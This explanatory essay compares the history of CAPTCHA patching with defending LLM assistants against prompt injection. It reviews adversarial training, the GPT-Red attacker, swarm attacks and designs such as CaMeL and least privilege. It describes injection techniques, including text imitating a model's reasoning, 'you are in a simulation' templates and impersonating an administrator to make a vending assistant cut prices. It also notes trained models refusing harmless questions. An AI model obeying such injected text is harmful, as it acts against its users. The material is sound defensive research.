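Yahoo's first CAPTCHA showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik compared the shapes in each image with stored shapes of letters and words, taking advantage of the test's vocabulary of fewer than 600 words. Their program solved 92% of Yahoo's puzzles and 33% of a harder version that required three words. According to *Up to the Challenge*, Blum, who had helped to invent the test, was "impressed . . . and grateful", while Manber of Yahoo said there was "more work to be done".

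Yahoo introduced a new version in August 2004. It replaced the words with random letters and digits, which made a word list useless, and added lines and arcs as clutter. Within months, Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft had tested it along with five other schemes in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. They wrote a short program for each scheme to separate the characters, then trained a neural network to read them one at a time. The share of puzzles this solves is

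*s* × *r*^*n*

where *s* is the share of images in which the program separates the characters correctly, *r* is the chance of reading one separated character, and *n* is the number of characters.

| Scheme | Separated correctly (*s*) | Each character read (*r*) | Average length (*n*) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
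| Yahoo, new version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, old version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Yahoo's patch is an example of overfitting. It blocked attacks that relied on a word list, but an attack that used no word list solved the new CAPTCHA more often than the old one.

The table also shows that the network could read most characters in every scheme once it knew where they were. Separating the characters was much harder when they touched, as Google's often did, or when lines crossed them.

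*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) then compared the network with 44 people on single characters under seven kinds of distortion and clutter. The network did at least as well as the people on all seven. As the ripples in the letters' strokes grew stronger, people's accuracy fell sharply, while the network still read over 96% of characters correctly at the strongest setting. The network had trained on 90,000 examples of each kind, which the people had not, but a spammer can train a network too. Website owners who distorted their letters further therefore made the test harder mainly for people.

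### Patches that lasted longer

Microsoft's researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA should test the ability to separate characters, which people still did far better than programs. They added arcs that looked like pieces of letters, so that a program could not easily tell which shapes were letters. Microsoft was using a version of this design for Hotmail by 2004.

The first effective public attack on the Microsoft CAPTCHA came in the summer of 2007. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* describes several regularities that Yan and El Ahmad found in 100 sample images. Every puzzle had eight characters. The thick arcs tended to be small and near the edge of the image, and unlike letters such as A and B, they never formed closed loops. A program that used these clues to delete the arcs separated the characters in over 90% of new images, taking about 80 milliseconds for each. Yan and El Ahmad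 estimated that a complete attack would solve about 60% of the puzzles, compared with Microsoft's target of 0.01%.

A patch that relied on a real gap between what people and programs can do lasted about three years, while Yahoo's extra clutter lasted a few months. These are only two cases, Microsoft kept adjusting its design in the meantime, and spammers may have had unpublished methods. But we would expect this difference if finding a new weakness takes longer than getting around added clutter.

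The bet also failed in a way the theory had not allowed for. Yan and El Ahmad broke Microsoft's test by exploiting patterns in its particular design, without solving the general problem of separating characters, so AI research gained little from the break.

Many websites next squeezed the letters together until they overlapped. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tried one set of tools on 15 popular schemes and broke 13, all but Google's and reCAPTCHA's. They counted a scheme as broken if a program solved at least 1% of its puzzles. reCAPTCHA was also hard for people, who solved an estimated 72–75% of its puzzles, compared with 89–98% for four of the broken schemes.

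Three years later, in *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues broke all eight schemes they tried, including reCAPTCHA, with a single solver that needed no adjustments. Earlier programs had separated the characters before reading them. This solver considered many ways to cut up the image, scored how much each piece looked like a character, and chose the best combination. Chellapilla and Simard had outlined the same idea ten years earlier but hadn't built it.

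Two of the companies redesigned their puzzles between 2011 and 2013. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the solver's success rate rose from 38.7% to 55.2%. reCAPTCHA distorted its letters more aggressively, and the rate fell slightly, from 22.7% to 22.3%. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page of their 2011 paper that its design advice is obsolete.

The 2014 team also measured how much more patching was possible. They gave people and the solver the same six-letter puzzles, moving the letters progressively closer together. Once the letters overlapped enough to bring the solver's success rate close to zero, people were solving fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

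### Pictures and paid solvers

Replacing text with another kind of puzzle did not help for long either. Bursztein and colleagues list several attempts, including a test that asked people to tell cats from dogs, which was broken in less than a year, and one that asked them to straighten a warped image, which was broken with 23 lines of code.

The most familiar replacement is the grid of photographs in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, where people select the squares that contain, say, a traffic light. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports that Google had made several major security updates that could defeat earlier solvers, which classified whole images. The paper's solver, which detected individual objects, still had a high success rate. As with Yahoo's new version, the updates addressed the attacks that Google had seen. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) studied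 the same type of grid again.

An attacker can also pay a person a small fee to solve the puzzle. No redesign can prevent this, because the test only checks whether a person gave the answer. Website owners may not know when it happens. Yan and El Ahmad mention a program that was opening Windows Live accounts in early 2008 and sending each puzzle to a remote server. Outsiders could not tell whether software or low-paid workers supplied the answers. Bursztein and colleagues thought in 2014 that hiring workers would cost an attacker less than rebuilding the team's own solver.

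If an automated attempt costs *c*, and paying a person to solve a puzzle costs *h*, software is the cheaper option only if its success rate *p* satisfies

*p* > *c* / *h*

Chellapilla and Simard explain the 0.01% target by saying that attackers would do better to hire people if automated attempts succeeded less often than that. This implies that a person costs about 10,000 times as much as an automated attempt.

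The same price limits what any puzzle can achieve. If workers charge £1 to solve 1,000 puzzles, even a puzzle that defeats all software adds only 0.1p to the cost of a fake account. It stops only spammers who expect to earn less than that from each account.

### What AI agents can solve now

General-purpose AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs without special training. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds of puzzle in real use. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognising something, at about the cost and speed of a person. They had much more trouble with puzzles that required pinpointing a position, reasoning about space in several steps, or following something across video frames.

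Even very capable models sometimes fail at puzzles that look easy. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a transcript from Anthropic in which one of its most powerful Claude models tried to pick the odd shape out of a set but kept changing its choice until the puzzle expired. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites 2025 results in which the best agents solved about 40% of a varied set of puzzles, far fewer than people did.

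A 40% success rate is enough for an attacker, though it would be poor for a person. Bursztein and colleagues counted a scheme as broken at 1%, and at 40% an agent has about a 92% chance of solving at least one puzzle in five tries. The gap between people and agents may also be closing, since *CaptchaMind* supplies 16,000 generated puzzles for training better solvers. Designers are still looking for tasks that people do better, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes puzzles that exploit a remaining "cognitive gap."

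Attackers can now automate their response to a redesign too. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) presents research on a solver that uses a fast image detector for familiar puzzles and a slower general model for the rest. The slower model's answers then become training data for the detector.

A website can alter its images so that the detector's accuracy drops to zero. But the alterations don't affect the slow model, and the solver soon uses that model's answers to retrain the detector. In a simulated year in which the website changed its alterations every month, the solver recovered every time. It recovered just as well when the slow model was right only about 70% of the time as when its answers were perfect. Monthly patching would therefore have given the website little protection, although real websites can also change the kind of puzzle, which would probably be harder to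 recover from.

### From puzzles to risk signals

In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues suggested that websites should also look at who was solving the puzzle. Someone with a good record could get an easy test or none, while a visitor from a suspicious internet address could get a harder one. They thought only large companies could do this, because it takes many users and a good understanding of network traffic.

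Google later built a version of this into reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 instead of showing a puzzle. The website decides how to treat visitors with low scores. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) treats this scoring as part of how a CAPTCHA works and says software now passes the tests faster than people do.

Signals spare most people the effort of solving puzzles, but they don't make the puzzles harder for programs to solve. Suppose a website's signals flag 95% of programs and 5% of people, and flagged visitors get a puzzle that programs solve 40% of the time. Only one person in 20 sees a puzzle, but 43% of programs still get in, 38% by solving the puzzle and 5% because they weren't flagged. If the website turns flagged visitors away instead, only 5% of programs get in, but 5% of people are locked out with no way to prove they're human.

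Attackers can easily fake some signals. Bursztein and colleagues found that the time people take to type a random string is very predictable, at about 2.6 seconds plus one second per character, but a program can wait that long too. An internet address with a good record is harder to fake. Blacklists help spam filters for the same reason.

### Do prompt patches rest on a similar gap?

A CAPTCHA works as long as people can do something that programs can't. A prompt patch instead depends on the model recognising attacks by a feature that attackers can't remove without making the attack fail.

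An attacker can ask for the code without using verse, so the shop's ban on poems resembles Yahoo's extra clutter. The broad patch, which covers the code in any form, is better because every attack must get the assistant to reveal the code, though the model may not recognise a disguised version.

The source of a piece of text would be the most useful feature for detecting indirect injection, but Ye and colleagues found that models judge source largely by style, which attackers can copy. A patch that tells the model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore leaves it with little to distinguish those instructions from legitimate ones.

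CAPTCHA theory also suggests a way to test a patch. Von Ahn and colleagues required a CAPTCHA to withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works, except for the random choices behind each puzzle. Likewise, the shop could give its testers the whole system prompt with the code blanked out.

Staff at the shop can get around the prompt much as paid solvers get around a CAPTCHA. A staff member who is entitled to the code can ask the assistant for it and pass it to a friend. No wording in the prompt can stop this, because the assistant was right to give the staff member the code.

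The shop is worse off than a website in one respect, because a leaked discount code keeps working until someone at the shop finds out and cancels it. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that a new solver can't undo the protection a CAPTCHA gave in the past, and a website can switch to a different puzzle for its next visitor.

The comparison with CAPTCHAs is also too pessimistic about how much defenders can improve. Website owners could not make people better at reading squashed letters, so every improvement in software narrowed the gap between human and machine ability that CAPTCHAs depended on. The developer of an assistant can switch to a model that is better at recognising attacks, or have the current one trained to be. Attackers can use better models too, so the assistant becomes harder to fool only if it improves faster than the attacks do.

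## Does training the model on attacks work better than patching its prompt?

A shop usually can't retrain the model behind its assistant, but the company that makes the model can. In adversarial training, the company attacks its own model, collects the attacks that work, and trains the model to respond to them properly. Adversarial training, like a prompt patch, starts from observed attacks. If trained models also fail against new attacks, the limits found so far come from learning from observed attacks in general rather than from prompts.

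Ideally, the company would find the model settings *θ* that give the best possible attack *a* the lowest success rate:

min over *θ* of [ max over *a* of success(*θ*, *a*) ]

Nobody can find every possible attack, so companies train models on the best attacks their people or programs can find. A model may learn to resist all of them and still fail against someone who searches better.

Even so, training might generalise better than a written rule. A patch works only if the model connects one sentence in its prompt with the attack in front of it. Training changes the model using thousands of examples in which the wording, the task and the secret vary. Since none of these reliably indicates an attack, the model is more likely to learn what the examples share, such as a command that comes from an email and not from the user. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, machine-written imitations of attacks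 greatly improved a classifier but hardly improved written reminders. Training also adds nothing to the prompt, so it doesn't crowd out other rules.

But a model can learn the wrong lesson from thousands of examples too. The trained models in Li and colleagues' study refused harmless exam questions because of where the questions appeared. Training also can't teach a model that a particular shop's discount code is secret. At best, it can make the model better at following whatever rule the shop writes.

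### Google's test on Gemini

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injection in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email, with invented private data for an attacker to steal.
2. They ran automated attacks on these conversations, then had a language model turn the successful ones into thousands of new attacks.
3. To get examples of good behaviour, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the replies in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

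In the third step, a prompt patch supplied the behaviour that the model then learned to produce without it.

The researchers included an email tool in the training but left out a calendar tool. They then ran new adaptive attacks to steal a passport number through each tool. TAP has a language model keep rewriting its most promising attacks. Actor-critic has one model write attacks and another suggest improvements. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack succeeded.

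| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of about 47 percentage points for each tool, so the training also helped with a tool it had not covered. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and TAP still nearly always worked on the calendar. Its success rate fell by only five points there, compared with 46 on email.

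The training looked much more effective against static attacks than against adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts involving five tools that the training had not covered. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

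The adaptive tests may still overstate the benefit of the training, because the researchers used the same attack methods to train the model and to test it. But Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, and the researchers think this made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which would hide part of the benefit.

They also directly compared training with a prompt patch, using TAP on the calendar tool. The patch told the model not to expose the user's private information, the same kind of warning they had used to produce the training examples.

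| Model | Success rate without the warning | Success rate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning helped far more than the training did. But the test suited the warning unusually well, because every attack was meant to expose private information, which is exactly what the warning forbids. The same warning could stop the assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when a user asks it to. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning overfits to their simple setting, in which an attack needs only one action from the model.

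The warning's position in the prompt also mattered. It came after the outside text, whereas a description of prompt injection with examples, placed before that text, helped only slightly. A patch that specifies the outcome to prevent and comes at the right point in the prompt can evidently work better than a round of training on the attacks it covers.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind (2025) expects such work to make attacks harder and costlier, not impossible.

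### Finding the attacks first

OpenAI tests its Atlas browser with a trained attacker, which speeds up the patch cycle because the company doesn't have to wait for someone to report an attack. In December 2025 the attacker found a new class of injections, some of which led the assistant through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the assistant, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users.

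OpenAI expects to stay ahead partly because its attacker can read the assistant's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Kurakin and colleagues later measured this kind of advantage at Google DeepMind. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from a weaker Gemini model in all 100 test scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, and in 92 when the attacker could read it.

An attacker trained once will eventually become too weak to teach the assistant much. OpenAI's next system therefore trained attackers and defenders together.

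### How GPT-Red learns

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. They argue that a trained attacker can supply far more attacks than the small collections that models tend to overfit. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which two sides improve by competing with each other. Each round goes like this:

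1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web, and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and a goal for the attack, such as sending out a password. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message as well.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and eventually submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
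5. The program plants the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing what the user asked for.
7. The program adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing everything.

The direct-injection exercises resemble the shop's problem. A system or developer message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker tries to make the model break it in a later message. A model that learns to keep many different secrets in these exercises should follow the shop's rule about the discount code more reliably.

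In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to stop an approach, then rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the model's private reasoning, so that the model treated the attacker's plan as its own. Ye and colleagues independently found the same kind of attack.

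The attacker and the defender both seem to have made lasting progress, unlike the spammer in the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, who kept returning to old tricks. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, and the defender became steadily more robust on tests outside its training. It also ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that never changed.

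Attackers can overfit too. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the defender it trained against and worse at beating others. Training it against many defenders kept it from settling on a few strategies, because it had to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI copied an arena run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, to compare GPT-Red with people. The arena hosted the contest in which participants had to hide their attacks from the user. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

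The gap is partly due to different conditions. People in the original contest divided their efforts among 13 models whose names they couldn't see, while GPT-Red could concentrate on GPT-5.1 and test its drafts. Testing made a large difference for GPT-5.5, which did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

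GPT-Red also attacked a real assistant that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, so the assistant's owner would have seen none of the failed attempts. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the assistant to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. It also got the assistant to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

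### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company says GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection benchmark as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. The model's ordinary abilities did not decline, and OpenAI also checked for over-refusal.

The remaining failure rate depends heavily on the test. The table combines results from the paper, the announcement and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Where OpenAI reports results for each version of GPT-5.6, the table uses the figure for Sol.

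| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the arena, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the arena copy | about 3.8% |
| Direct injections imitating the model's reasoning | about 4% |
| Difficult attacks and tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The same attacks that imitate a model's reasoning had beaten GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, so the improvement was large. For some tests in the bottom row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The row also includes coding tasks, which OpenAI had left out of this training. Some of what the model learned clearly carried over to these tests, but it resisted attacks much less reliably than in the tests above. Some apparent failures in the bottom row may be grading errors.

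The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a 3.8% success rate adds up over hundreds of attempts. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if most successes came from a few easy scenarios.

GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for training and for most of the tests. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red produces in particular, and only tests with a different attacker can show how much of its robustness is more general.

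Willison (2026) describes a test by outsiders, though on a different model. People emailed an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, a true success rate above 0.05% would be unlikely. But many people probably tried similar attacks, and a few skilled attackers could have done better.

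The assistant's prompt also had rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails. Willison credits the training that AI companies now give their models, but the test can't separate the effect of the training from that of the rules.

### What replayed attacks leave out

Newer models resist attacks from the Gray Swan arena much better than older ones. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the arena on each model, or slightly fewer on models that can't read images. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

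However, these attacks are static, and most had originally beaten weaker models. Such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in the contest, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. A low score on the whole collection is therefore weak evidence of how well a robust model would resist attacks developed against it directly.

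Attackers in the contest showed no sign of running out of successes. For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some of these successes came from reusing attacks that had worked. One template, which attackers used to tell the model that it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Training could plausibly stop a family of attacks like this one, but new families would still get through.

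### A swarm of attackers

Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker to test whether the low scores meant the problem was nearly solved. They generated 100 scenarios in which an assistant has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the assistant to record made-up blood pressure readings. The attacker's text appears in the last information the assistant receives before replying. The attack succeeds only if the assistant's next step is to use the tool the attacker wants, with almost exactly the details the attacker wants.

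Most of the attackers' goals in this dataset are harmless in themselves. A model might refuse to send out a password because that is dangerous, even if it can't distinguish an injected command from the user's request. A harmless goal tests whether it can make that distinction. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they make up a ransomware attack.

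The researchers attacked each scenario with a swarm of 16 copies of a language model, working in eight pairs. Each copy could test 20 attacks, for a total of 320. The pairs started with different strategies, shared notes and could see the best attacks found so far. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded when it used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Within 150 tests | Within 320 tests |
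|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust, but it still failed in about a third of scenarios. Testing it only against weaker attackers would have been misleading, because when the three Flash models attacked it in the same comparison, none succeeded in any scenario within 150 tests. As an attacker, Argon was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task and at wording the command so that it didn't arouse suspicion.

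Attackers can also learn from a log. In one experiment, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any strategies from earlier runs and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 tests. When the swarm could add each successful strategy to a shared list and use it in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. The table's results come from a fixed list built by attacking an older Gemini model, so an attacker that kept learning might have beaten Argon more often too.

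These figures don't measure everyday risk, because the researchers switched off Google's usual protections around its models and most attackers can't test 320 messages on the same scenario unnoticed. Models may also resist harmful goals better than harmless ones. In a smaller experiment with Google's protections on, a swarm using GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six of them within 25 tests. But this experiment also changed the attacker, the scenarios and the number of tests allowed, so it doesn't show how much the protections helped.

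The study also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Argon differs from the older Gemini models in many other ways. But its results fit the pattern in Google's and OpenAI's own tests. Models have become much better at resisting the kinds of attacker that companies have already used against them, but a stronger attacker still finds attacks that work. Training seems to carry over to new attacks better than most prompt patches do, but it has the same limit, because companies can train only on attacks they can find.

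This also means that a model can become less secure without changing. Within 150 tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks by another copy of itself in 73% of scenarios, but attacks by Argon in only 34%. A shop that keeps the same model and prompt will face attackers using newer models. Those models' safety filters, which Google turned off for the study, may block some of these attackers.

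## How to patch a deployed assistant

A shop can't retrain the model behind its assistant, but it can patch more carefully than the developer who banned poems. It should first cancel the leaked discount code, because changing the assistant won't stop customers who already have the code from using it. The table then lists eight steps.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the attack several times | One refusal may be luck | Arithmetic |
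| 2. Ask why it worked | The obvious feature may not be the cause | Mostly judgement |
| 3. Write variants and hold some families back | A replay tests only the attack already seen | Experiments |
| 4. Choose between the prompt, code and permissions | A check in code doesn't depend on wording | Experiments on particular designs, judgement about which one fits |
| 5. Replay old attacks and harmless requests | Patches interfere with each other and cause refusals | Experiments |
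| 6. Let an adaptive attacker try within a stated budget | Static tests make defences look too strong | Experiments |
| 7. Record why the rule exists | Someone will have to decide whether to delete it | Judgement |
| 8. Retest or remove it when the model changes | Models differ in how they read the same prompt | Experiments |

The experiments test these steps one at a time. None compares a team that follows all eight steps with one that only replays the last attack, so the sequence as a whole is based on judgement.

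### Finding out what went wrong

A model's output is partly random, so the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If the poem request gets the code out 30% of the time, a single replay will fail 70% of the time even if the patch does nothing. The developer should first measure how often the attack works on the old prompt, then try it on the new one enough times that an unbroken run of failures would be unlikely if the patch had no effect. At 30%, that takes nine tries, because all nine would fail against an unchanged prompt only 4% of the time (0.7^9).

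Changing one feature of the attack at a time can show whether the verse or the playful tone mattered. It also helps to identify what made the damage possible. In both the poem and the translation, the model had the code in its context but didn't need it to answer. Every other attack on the code, including any not yet invented, also depends on the model having the code.

To write variants, the developer keeps the suspected cause and changes everything else. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how much this can reveal. On a recent model without a defence, no attack worked in selected cases from an existing benchmark, but 17.5% worked in newly written cases. The 17.5% is a rough estimate, because all the reported success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of about 40 cases.

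A colleague who hasn't seen the patch should write some of the attacks, and the developer should keep whole families of attacks out of the working set. If the working set contains a poem and the held-out set contains a limerick, passing the test is little evidence that the patch stops attacks that use translation. Once the developer has patched against a held-out attack, its family is no longer held out, and the developer should replace it with a new one.

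### Choosing where the fix goes

A prompt patch suits rules that the model has to interpret, such as how to talk to an angry customer, provided an occasional failure is acceptable. Rules that a program can check belong in code. If the assistant never needs to do something, the developer should remove its ability to do it.

The best fix for the discount code is to keep it out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations into separate programs that the model can call, since nobody can extract a credential that the model never sees. At the shop, this works as follows:

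1. The developer deletes the code from the prompt and adds a function that applies the staff discount to an order.
2. When someone asks for the discount, the assistant calls the function with the order number.
3. The shop's software checks which account is logged in.
4. It applies the discount only if the account belongs to a member of staff and the order is theirs.

A customer may still persuade the assistant to call the function, but the call will fail. The bans on poems, translation and spelling no longer protect anything, so the developer can delete them. Customers can then ask for birthday verses again and check the spelling of "Siobhán" on a mug. The software can also cap each employee's discounted purchases, which limits how much employees can buy for friends.

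This applies least privilege, the principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that a model should have no more privileges than whoever is interacting with it. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C warns that the worst case is the same as giving an attacker direct access to the model's tools. The shop can therefore judge each tool by what a hostile customer could do with it. Restricting access does make the assistant somewhat less convenient, since one that can see only the logged-in customer's orders can't help someone trace a gift that a relative bought.

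If the code had to stay in the prompt, an output filter would be the next best choice. It stops exact copies, as Deep's tests showed, but misses paraphrased or encoded ones. Deep and colleagues suggest adding a second check for the meaning of the secret, though they accept that such a check can't be fully deterministic.

Some problems have to be fixed in the prompt. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to promise a coat at half price. The order system still charges the full price, but the shop now has to deal with a dispute and perhaps an embarrassing screenshot. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists such screenshots among the main risks for customer-service chatbots. A filter that blocked every mention of a discount would also stop the assistant from telling customers about the summer sale. A reasonable prompt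 patch would tell the assistant to offer only the discounts listed in the shop's offers database.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Account checks help less with an email assistant, because its user is allowed to read and send everything an attacker wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle for such assistants. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build this in.

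| Pattern | How it works | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Injected text can still change the content of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
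| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | The second model can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Injected text can still change the content of an email |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't respond to details in the message |

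CaMeL, which appeared in 2025, combines the dual-model and code patterns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both explain its design. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it goes through these steps:

1. A planning model, which sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program to read the calendar, format the entries and email them to the boss.
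2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries. The planning model never sees them.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a written policy to these labels and allows or blocks the action.

A command hidden in a calendar entry can mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to a program that the planning model has already written.

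### What the separation costs

CaMeL makes assistants less useful, by amounts that vary widely across tests and models. In its original tests, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it on industrial tasks that several agents handle together, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its whole program before seeing any data, and some tasks needed a step that became apparent only later.

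CaMeL works less well with small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a user's own device. With CaMeL, the models completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, down from 59.4%, and processed more than three times as much text. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of cases.

Their alternative, CapLite, leaves security decisions to fixed rules in code. The model commits to its actions before it reads any outside text. An action that changes something goes ahead only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target exactly. Otherwise CapLite asks the user. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and because the limits are in code, they should also hold against attacks that adapt. But CapLite completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, about half as many as the undefended agents.

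A stricter defence doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access various defences left open. Two defences that scored almost the same differed by 37 percentage points in the share of harmless tasks they stopped the agent from completing. The shop would therefore learn more by testing a defence on its own customers' requests than from published averages. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied systems that track where data comes from, as CaMeL does, and found that rearranging the agents and their tools could recover only part of the lost usefulness.

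### What the separation leaves open

Even when an assistant's actions are chosen in advance, their content can vary. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* shows that a rule about where messages may go can still allow a message that contains a secret.

Some users also ask an assistant to follow the instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so an attack got through when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

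Agents that work together can undo the separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one CaMeL agent could copy outside text into its instructions to another, which then treated that text as if it came from its user. Across five models, an average of 0.2% of attacks succeeded this way, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. When the agents passed outside data through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded.

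The most important gap for the shop is that CaMeL and CapLite both treat the user's messages as trusted. They defend against indirect injection, but the shop's attackers are its customers, whose messages go straight to the planning model, so the shop still needs the account check.
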